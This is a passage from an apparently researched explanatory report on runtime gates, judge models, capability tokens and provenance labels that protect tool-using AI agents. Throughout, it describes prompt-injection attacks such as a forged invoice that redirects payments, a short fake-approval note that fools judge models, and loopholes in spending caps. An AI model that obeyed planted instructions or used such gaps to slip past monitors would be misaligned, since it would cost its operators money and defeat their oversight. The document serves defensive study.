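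*s*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ 1,000

and then adds *v* to the total. A day's payments to one supplier might go like this:

| Proposed payment | Already sent today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | $500 | Allow |
| $300 | $500 | $800 | Allow |
| $300 | $800 | $1,100 | Block |
| $200 | $800 | $1,000 | Allow |

The blocked payment leaves the total at $800, so the later $200 payment fits. The gate could instead have reduced the $300 payment to $200, but then the supplier would have received a partial payment that nobody requested. Ray points out that the date must come from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date, it could book today's payment against tomorrow's total.

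This rule caught a payment that a check on each amount alone would have allowed. But it limits only what each recipient gets. If the agent sends $300 to each of ten recipients, $3,000 leaves the account and no recipient's total exceeds $300. With twelve recipients, the agent can send up to $12,000 a day without breaking the rule. The company can also cap the total of all payments. With an overall cap of $2,500, the gate allows the first eight $300 payments, which total $2,400, and blocks the ninth.

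Other gaps come from how the gate defines a recipient and a day. A supplier with two bank accounts has two totals if the gate identifies recipients by account number. If the daily total resets at midnight, an agent can send $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A limit over any 24-hour period would stop that, and InfoQ (2026) reports that windows tied to clock boundaries such as midnight were planned but not yet available when Dogwood was released. In AWS's system, a "policy session" sets which history a rule can use, so a cap that counts only one session's payments would restart from zero in the next. The gate might also approve two payments if it checks both at the same moment against the old total.

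### What gates can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out the limits of this method for any mechanism that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a policy. Such a mechanism's decision can depend only on the program's steps up to that point, so it can enforce only policies whose violations happen at a definite point. Computer scientists call these safety properties, although they need not concern safety in the everyday sense. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is one, since the first message after the revocation breaks it and nothing later can repair it.

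In symbols, let *P* be the set of permitted runs, *x* a run, and *x*≤*n* its first *n* steps. *P* is a safety property if

*x* ∉ *P* ⟹ ∃*n* ∀*y*: *x*≤*n* · *y* ∉ *P*.

In words, every forbidden run has some opening stretch that no continuation *y* could bring back within the policy.

Ray extends this to agents. An agent's payments and emails may be impossible to undo, and its gate usually blocks one call and lets the agent continue. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of calls can get a violation past it, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes a call in a run that complies with the policy. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve by blocking every call.

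The theorem assumes that the gate has correct information about everything its rules depend on, such as the amount of a payment or whether the user has revoked access. Under that assumption, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognize which histories still comply. A daily cap requires storing one number per recipient per day, and revocation requires storing a single yes or no.

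One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate updates its record after each call and blocks any call that would turn a compliant history into a violating one. *Sapien* (2026) bases a policy language on the same idea. Each policy describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the gate allows a call only if the history so far, plus that call, could still become one of them.

Conversely, a transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, it forbids some run that could, at every step, still continue into a permitted one. Suppose an agent proposes that run one call at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in a permitted run that begins the same way, where it must allow the call in order to be transparent. So it allows every call, and the forbidden run takes place. Letting the gate decide partly at random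 doesn't help. Ray presents much of this as an adaptation of older results, with the irreversibility of agents' actions as the main change.

### "Every payment is eventually confirmed"

A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation from the supplier is not a safety property, because it is never definitely broken. However long the company has waited, the confirmation could still arrive. When an agent proposes a payment, a gate that blocks it may stop one that the supplier would have confirmed, and a gate that allows it cannot recover the money if no confirmation arrives. Schneider made the same point about online shops, where no monitor of this kind can guarantee that a customer who pays will get the service.

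Theorists have described a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which could hold back the payment until the confirmation comes. This works if the payment can wait and "confirmation" means the company's own sign-off. The rule then becomes "no payment without prior sign-off", which is a safety property. It doesn't work if the confirmation must come from the supplier, because a supplier won't confirm money it hasn't received.

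"Confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, but Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce it, since the monitor cannot stop time from passing. "Confirmed before the agent takes five more actions" is enforceable because the gate can refuse the fifth action. So is "no second payment to a supplier until it confirms the first." These rules limit the damage from a missing confirmation but do not make the supplier reply.

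According to InfoQ, AWS plans to let Dogwood users write rules about what must eventually happen. Such a rule could trigger an alert or start a follow-up when a confirmation is overdue, but a gate that only screens calls could not guarantee the outcome.

All these results also assume that every relevant action reaches the gate in a form it can recognize. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the program can send one, and an agent with a shell or a browser has many. Rules that depend on the history also need reliable records, including where data came from, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found when it tried to test such rules on existing benchmarks.

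### Checking the rules themselves

Before a company switches on a set of rules, it would like to know whether they ever block anything. Ray proves that in a rich enough policy language, no program can answer even this basic question for every policy. The language only needs two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so for any program one can write a policy that blocks something if and only if that program eventually stops. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

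Despite this result, a gate can enforce such a policy, because it only has to work out one step at a time. The result shows only that no single method can analyse all such policies, so a particular one may still be analysable.

It also leaves out the rules that companies most often want. Spending caps, quotas, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after revocation" all fit in a simpler language, where counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. A new day gets a new counter, so nothing has to be reset. A finite search can check these policies, for two reasons. Once a recipient's total has passed $1,000, the exact amount no longer matters, so an analysis can treat all larger totals as one case. And because each recipient has a separate total, a cap that can fail for anyone can fail in a run with only one recipient, so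 checking one is enough. Ray shows that the search needs only a modest amount of memory (it is in the class PSPACE), though in the worst case it could take very long. A rule such as "this month's refunds may not exceed this month's sales" compares two counters, so it falls outside this language.

Larger policies can also be analysed. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind gate for shell commands whose rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved seven guarantees about a policy of 24 rules, covering runs of any length, including that data marked secret never leaves the local machine. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks them and rejects any that are invalid.

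Such a proof covers the rule as written, which may not be the rule the company meant. If amounts are in cents, as they were for the bill-paying agent, a cap written as 1000 blocks every payment above $10, and an analysis will correctly confirm that no recipient gets more than 1000. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." *NOMOS* similarly notes that a gate with no judgement of its own will enforce a defective rule exactly as written.

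Writing good rules therefore takes much of the effort. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate plain-language instructions into Cedar, with a checker that rejects rules mentioning things that don't exist in the system. In field tests, the main difficulty was overly strict rules. If the gate stops too much useful work, developers turn it off. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux. AWS lets developers first run a rule in a mode that only logs what it would have decided, which should expose many overly strict rules before they block anything.

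### Rules that need judgement

The rule "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list" requires two checks. Looking up the recipient is exact, but deciding whether the email contains personal data is not, because an ordinary sentence may mention a customer's illness without any number or keyword to match. For such questions, developers often use a second language model as a judge. It gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold.

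The gate can then let a violating call through (a miss) or stop a compliant one (a false block). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any given information, there is a lowest false-block rate that a decision rule can achieve at each miss rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics that Ray applies to gates. The Slack message that might contain a secret key was the extreme case, in which the two error rates always added up to 1.

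Telling a judge model where an instruction came from can make it much better at spotting unauthorized tool calls. Ray took 123 tool calls and showed judges each one twice, with the same wording, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the action could only guess which version was unauthorized. With the source included, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and rated the two versions as equally risky in the rest.

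Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and the gate misses 10% of harmful calls and falsely blocks 1% of good ones:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 good calls | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The gate blocks about 109 calls, and only 9 of them (8%) are harmful. Catching the tenth harmful call would barely change that share. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Sistla and colleagues expect the same pattern in real use, where attacks are rare, even for a gate with exact rules.

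### What calibration can promise

Calibration means using examples to choose the threshold. Ray analyses a method that provides a guarantee. The operator collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the operator accepts a probability δ that a task contains an uncaught violation, and tasks have at most *H* steps, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

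*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1) δ / *H*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. On average, at most a share δ of tasks will then let a violation through. The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but future violations must resemble the collected ones.

Longer tasks require more known violations to meet the guarantee. With δ = 5%, the operator needs at least 19 for a one-step task and 399 for a 20-step task. With fewer, *k* is zero and the method sets the threshold so low that the gate blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee, which does not limit false blocks. Calibrating on whole tasks removes the dependence on length, but the operator needs a representative sample of whole tasks. The guarantee is an average over many possible samples and deployments, so any one gate may do worse.

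Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents. The items were 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Given one item of each kind, the judges rated the attacker's goal as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations were too few for calibration. At a 10% target, Google's small Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, above the target.

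These figures probably understate how well a good gate would work today. The judges were older than the best current models, and they had only bare instructions, with no history or tool results. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, a judge with 7 billion parameters and a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of good calls. The gap between the two tests suggests that a threshold that works well on one kind of violation may be nearly useless on another.

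Calibration also fails when an attacker can change what the judge reads. Ray added a note of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. Eight of eleven judges then missed significantly more violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%. The two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer, but the test was too small to be sure of that difference. The note would not have affected the daily cap, because text cannot change the sum of $800 and $300.

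Finally, Ray put judges in front of a working agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in 949 AgentDojo tasks per condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, high threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

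The stricter gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls of any kind. In the office-work tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, it cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance across the different kinds of task. In a rerun, a few attacks succeeded only with a gate in place, because a blocked agent sometimes tried something else. Stronger agents and judges would change all of these numbers. Still, the smaller judge blocked 78% of calls, which shows that a low attack rate means little unless the share of calls blocked is reported with it.

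### Rules and judges compared

Sistla and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Tether runs each shell command on a disposable copy of the files, holds back its network requests, observes what the command does, and only then applies its rules. It makes the changes real if the rules allow everything the command did, and discards them otherwise. For instance, an agent can upload a harmless report. If it then copies a confidential inventory into that report and repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks the upload because copying gave the report the inventory's label.

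The alternative was Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command before it runs. Sistla and colleagues tested it with its normal settings and again with Tether's rules added to its instructions. All the gates judged the same recorded runs by coding agents, some of which included an attack:

| Benchmark | Gate | Attacks blocked | Good runs blocked |
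|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could track every action. That leaves out attacks that a rule of this kind cannot recognize, such as malicious code written into a file the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena need a judgement about content. They also refined their policy by trying successive versions on benchmark runs, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on unfamiliar work.

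Tether also observed what each command did, while Auto Mode read only the command and so could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts. So some of Tether's advantage comes from observing effects rather than from using fixed rules, and a model that received the same observations might close part of the gap. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's rules already blocked a third as many good runs as Tether and missed only two attacks.

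When attacks are rare, both systems stop far more good runs than attacks. Across the two benchmarks combined, Tether blocked 4.7% of good runs. In 10,000 runs that included 10 attacks, Tether would catch all 10 and stop about 465 good runs, while Auto Mode with the added rules would catch about 9 and stop about 345. Most of Tether's false blocks were arguably reasonable, though. In 50 of the 74, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't asked it to change. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent uses nothing from them.

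Fixed rules have advantages that these totals don't show. Auto Mode sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, which makes its decisions hard to audit. An attacking agent got around early versions of Tether in 40% of attempts, but the developers traced each success to a specific gap, such as a second name for the same file, and closed it. The success rate fell to zero within three versions. Rules also take little compute. *NOMOS* reports decisions within microseconds, whereas a judge has to process text for every call. And rules don't always hinder the agent's work. In tests of simple checks on arguments and database records, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a forbidden change could raise the share of tasks completed, because the change would have silently corrupted records that the rest of the task relied on.

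A gate can use both methods, as *Sapien* does by sending a model only the conditions that need judgement. Running two judges side by side and blocking a call when either objects is weaker. If each falsely blocks 1% of good calls, together they block between 1% and 2%, and one misleading note may fool both. Ray found a single rewrite that got past two large judges at once for 41% of a selected set of violations.

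The judge works better when an exact rule decides which calls it has to review. Suppose the 10,000 calls in the earlier example are emails, and 9,000 of them go to people on the approved list. A lookup clears those 9,000, and the judge reviews the remaining 1,000, including all 10 harmful ones. It still catches 9 of them but falsely blocks about 10 emails instead of 100.

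## Limiting the credentials and data behind a call

Whether a transfer is correct can depend on who chose the destination account, even when the tool, arguments and bank key are identical. Suppose the bill-paying agent proposes to send $480 to account 55120968, which the company has never paid before. The payment is correct if the company's bookkeeper typed that number after phoning the paper supplier, but the company loses $480 if a thief put it in an email under the supplier's name.

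Ray's paired tool calls showed that a judge model can make some use of this information. Ordinary software can also use it by narrowing what each credential permits and recording where each argument came from.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, let users choose a file for debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write to that folder, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

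The compiler was a deputy for two parties, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate whose permission it meant to use for a given file. Hardy found no good patch, since banning names in the system folder would have stopped users with legitimate access to it, and every new exception either opened a security hole or broke a working program. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user then supplies a capability for the output file instead of its name, and nobody can supply a capability they don't hold.

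*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the agent version with a set *R* of permissions. A confused deputy arises when

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

and the agent acts on the target anyway. An employee who may not open the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary, for instance, and the agent looks it up with its own access.

Someone other than its user can steer an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may receive a request as a sentence inside a document, whereas an operating system would receive an explicit command.

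### An invoice with a changed account number

The forged invoice takes this route to the bank:

1. The bookkeeper tells the agent to pay this month's invoices.
2. The agent reads the inbox. One email, apparently from the paper supplier, contains a $480 bill and a note that the supplier has moved to a new bank account, 55120968.
3. The model emits a `transfer` call with that account and 48,000 cents.
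4. The call fits the schema, so the runtime runs `transfer` with the company's bank key, which can pay any account.
5. The bank receives a valid order and carries it out.

The thief has no right to move the company's money, but the agent does. The email didn't need to contain a suspicious command, because the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice and an account number is a normal part of an invoice.

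The supplier-list rule described earlier would block this payment, but a developer has to add it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the account or amount in a call is authorized. In a demonstration with a mocked payment system, LangChain ran a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. A gate that compared the account with the operator's own list, which the attacker's text could not change, refused the same call.

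### How well models resist on their own

Recent models ignore most planted instructions, but the measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the test. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 140 multi-step browser attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection through many kinds of content, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.6% of the time. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, measured a 33.2% success rate against GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Ray also used. They had set the model's reasoning effort to none, which may explain part of the gap.

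Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The leading models do seem to be getting more resistant, though. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Of these, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains a model to attack other models, reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injection better than the company's earlier models in every evaluation.

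Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that their zero attack success rate does not show immunity, because AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the model. In large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have broken every leading model included. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each email had an independent 1.5% chance of success, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeded.

Attacks that resemble the user's own task are harder for models to resist. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a companion benchmark that presents the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's request. Fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorized call in 19% of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models did so in 60%. GLM-4.7 attempted it in 28% of trials with a crude injection and in 100% with this framing, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. The results count attempts in one researcher's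 sandbox tests. But a changed bank account is exactly this kind of attack, and companies often choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as invoices.

### A permission for one payment

Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, replaces the agent's standing credential with capability tokens, each of which permits one narrow kind of action for a limited time. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal against the developer's rules and issues a signed token if it passes. A gateway verifies the token's signature, expiry, remaining budget and owner, confirms that the token covers this action and resource, and forwards the call to the tool server.

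The sample rule for sending money shows what a token can limit:

| Field | Sample value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write, bank transfers | The token is useless for anything else |
| Purpose | Paying a bill or sending a payment | The engine refuses other declared purposes |
| Prerequisite | A valid token for reading the balance | The agent must follow the expected order of work |
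| Lifetime | 30 seconds | A stolen token soon stops working |
| Budget | 1 call | A second payment needs a second check |
| Exclusion group | Financial writes | The session cannot combine this power with certain others |
| Bound argument | Recipient | The account must have a trusted source |

Without the last row, the forged invoice would pass, because the agent would be making one transfer, within 30 seconds, to pay a bill. The model supplies the declared purpose, so a deceived model will supply an acceptable one. The agent could then request another token for the next forged invoice. The budget limits the number of calls but not the dollar amount, and the token's fields don't include the recipient, which matters if someone can change a call after approval.

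Narrow tokens work much better when the task itself is narrow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an agent that a user has asked only to summarize invoices. A planted request for a payment reaches it, and it passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential and pays. In AgentCap, an agent can delegate only what it holds. If a parent token has budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must keep the same action and resource and satisfy

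*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

A token for reading email therefore can't be turned into one for paying bills, but the finance agent is still dangerous if the rules let it obtain a payment token in its own name.

Hardy's capability was more specific than the sample rule because it identified the exact file. The rule covers transfers in general, so the recipient is still just a number that anyone can supply, like the file name typed into the compiler. A closer equivalent would be a token for paying one known supplier up to a fixed amount, which is related to the signed payment mandates covered under funds transfers.

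AgentCap checks the recipient by tracking where values come from. Developers mark sources as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the text of emails. During a run, the system records which values each source supplied. It rejects a bound argument whose value appears only in untrusted content, so a payment to 55120968 gets no token. If the bookkeeper had typed the same number into the request, the payment would go through.

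The system also keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8. Every refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and every normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three refusals in a row bring the starting score down to 0.274, and the agent loses all its powers. This could be harsh on honest agents. The sample rule requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so under the default settings a single mistaken refusal would block further payments until about 79 normal outcomes had followed.

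On AgentDojo's 949 attacked runs, AgentCap cut attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. On InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4, while ordinary task completion fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, and verifying one took 80. Task completion would probably fall further in other settings, because Suresh and Gao consulted the benchmark's task descriptions when writing each policy. They froze the policies before testing, but a company's staff will ask for things that no policy author has listed.

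### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, labels each value when it enters the system and keeps the label attached. It builds on a two-model design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads only the user's request and plans the tool calls. A quarantined model reads emails and documents but cannot call tools, and the privileged model never reads its output. Willison explains both designs in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

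In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before any tool runs. For the paper supplier's bill, the plan might be:

```python
invoice = get_invoice("paper supplier")
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Find the amount in cents", invoice)
transfer(to=account, amount=amount)
```

Text in the email cannot add a step to this program. If the email also contains a request for the customer list, the quarantined model can at worst return a wrong account number. That is still enough for a thief to divert the payment. The DeepMind researchers identified this flaw in Willison's original design, and CaMeL fixes it by running the plan in its own interpreter.

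*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter labels `invoice` as coming from email, and `account` inherits that label because the program computed it from `invoice`. When the program reaches `transfer`, the developer's rule checks the label on `to`. If it accepts only accounts from the user or the supplier list, CaMeL refuses the payment or asks the user. The list of permitted readers prevents leaks similarly, for example by keeping a salary out of an email to a supplier.

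Outsiders still have some influence. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices today and hold the others, the sender of an email can get an invoice paid today by calling it "overdue".

Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, other software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model of all its possible paths and test each path against the rules. The check can confirm that no path pays a recipient taken from untrusted data. It can also confirm that every path that opens an incident ticket later closes it. A gate that screens one call at a time cannot enforce this second kind of rule, which requires a later action. If a path fails, the planner receives it as feedback and tries again. The check confirms only that the plan includes the closing step, which may still fail when it runs.

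Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the text safely as data. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its plan. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

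Across 949 attacks per model, average success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with the separate channels. CaMeL ran without any rules about data in these tests, so the figures cover planted instructions but not forged data such as a false account number. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channels reduced it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively.

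Other measurements of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its original completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a re-run in which all 629 attacks failed but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. A competitor's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it does badly unless the tool descriptions specify the output format. Tallam and Miller also say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, although Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small and cheap.

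### Monitors for agents that plan as they go

Many tasks cannot be fully planned at the start. Two 2026 systems let the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, and the systems check where the resulting call came from.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep a graph of everything that happens in a run. Each message, tool call and result is a point, with a link from every event to later events that may depend on it. Their monitor, FORGE, applies rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. A rule for payments could read:

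```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The invoice email is untrusted input, so it is tainted. The model's next message depends on the whole conversation, including the email, so that message and the `transfer` call that follows are also tainted, and the monitor blocks the payment. The weakness is that the monitor would also block payment of the electricity bill, even if the user had typed that account number, because the model wrote that call after reading the same email.

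Palumbo and colleagues compared this broad approach with rules that examine each action separately, asking whether the user requested its effect and whether its target has an acceptable source. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results in every condition:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
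| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.9 s |
| Rules on everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.2 s |
| Rules on each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.7 s |

The narrower rules stopped nearly as many attacks and let agents complete almost twice as many tasks. The check takes a median of under a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the added time comes from agents trying again after a refusal. This affects some runs far more than others, which would explain why the median run time rose by only 6% while the mean rose by 30%.

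The graph can also require a particular influence, such as an approval, before a call. In a drug-safety system with several agents, a rule let an agent query the US Food and Drug Administration's records only if that same instance of the agent had received approval. Agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without the rule. Adding it prevented all such queries, and all 15 answers were still correct.

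*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call to a short form with fixed options. Ordinary code fills in some entries, such as whether the tool sends data outside the company, and a language model fills in others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then decide how to handle the call. For the forged invoice, the recipient entry should be "untrusted", and a rule can refuse the payment or require approval. Another language model drafts the rules beforehand, and Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples, checks them against a list of safety requirements.

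ActGov stopped every attack on AgentDojo with four different models. Zhang and colleagues also ran CaMeL under the same conditions. The systems' costs on AgentDojo compare as follows:

| System | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with | Change in ordinary tasks completed | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms per check |
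| FORGE, rules on each action | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | −21.2 points | 1.8 s per run on average |
| CaMeL, adapted | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | −67.4 points | A second model reads all outside content |
| ActGov | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | −12.3 points | A model fills in part of each form |

Only the two DeepSeek rows come from the same test. The GPT-4o rows start from very different attack rates, so they are a poor basis for ranking AgentCap against FORGE. AgentCap's low overhead also reflects how little it tracks. The attacks that still succeeded used arguments that the policy did not bind, fields that nobody had labelled, or goals that needed only a written reply and no tool. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ActGov prevented attacks that had succeeded 6% of the time but reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by 12 percentage points. That is worthwhile for wire transfers but probably not for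 sorting a calendar.

### What labels cannot settle

Labels are exact only while ordinary code moves the data. When a model reads an email and writes something new, software cannot tell which parts of the email shaped the result. Suppose the email contains no account number but claims that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the company pays today. The agent pays the right supplier at the right account, three weeks early. A check that matches values would miss this because no argument in the call came from the email.

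Treating everything the agent has read as an influence would catch this payment, but it would also block the electricity bill. Sistla and colleagues accept a milder version of this problem in Tether, the shell-command gate described earlier. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. ActGov instead uses a model to identify where an argument came from. That works when the model reads carefully, but a misleading note in the email might fool it, as Ray's short notes fooled judges. Suresh and Gao leave for future work the problem of preserving labels when an agent saves a summary to memory and reads it back in a later session.

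Some tasks require the agent to act on what outsiders write, such as paying an invoice, where the amount normally comes from the supplier. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, includes many tasks in which the agent must follow legitimate instructions from third parties. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents using the adapted CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 60% under ActGov and 77% without a defence.

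Developers can relax a rule for a particular value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of these labels, includes an "endorse" operation that replaces a value's label with a clean one, but someone still has to decide when to use it. Tallam and Miller would let low-risk reads through, ask for a light confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and keep full checks for payments and outgoing email. Willison worries that people who receive too many confirmation requests will start approving everything.

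Writing the policies may be the largest burden. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool found that their customer-service policy made the permission to delete a customer impossible to obtain, because its prerequisite conflicted with an exclusion rule. Automated drafting helps, but the resulting policies don't transfer well to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the policy they had developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn's tasks, no attack succeeded, but completion of ordinary tasks fell to 10%. A policy that a model writes for each task can also be too narrow. Progent, an earlier system that works this way, completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78% for AgentCap, partly because it blocked legitimate values the model had not anticipated.

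When a supplier does change banks, even a perfect policy can't verify the new account. The account number appears only in an email, as it would in a fraud, until somebody phones the supplier and adds it to the trusted list.

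## Approval by a person

Phoning the supplier to check a new account number helps only before the payment goes out, so the runtime has to hold the transfer until someone at the company approves it.

When the model outputs the call, the runtime stores it and shows the bookkeeper a description, such as "Pay $480.00 to account 55120968, which is not on the supplier list." The runtime runs `transfer`, with the stored arguments, only after the bookkeeper approves. If the bookkeeper refuses, the runtime returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model can try something else or end the task.

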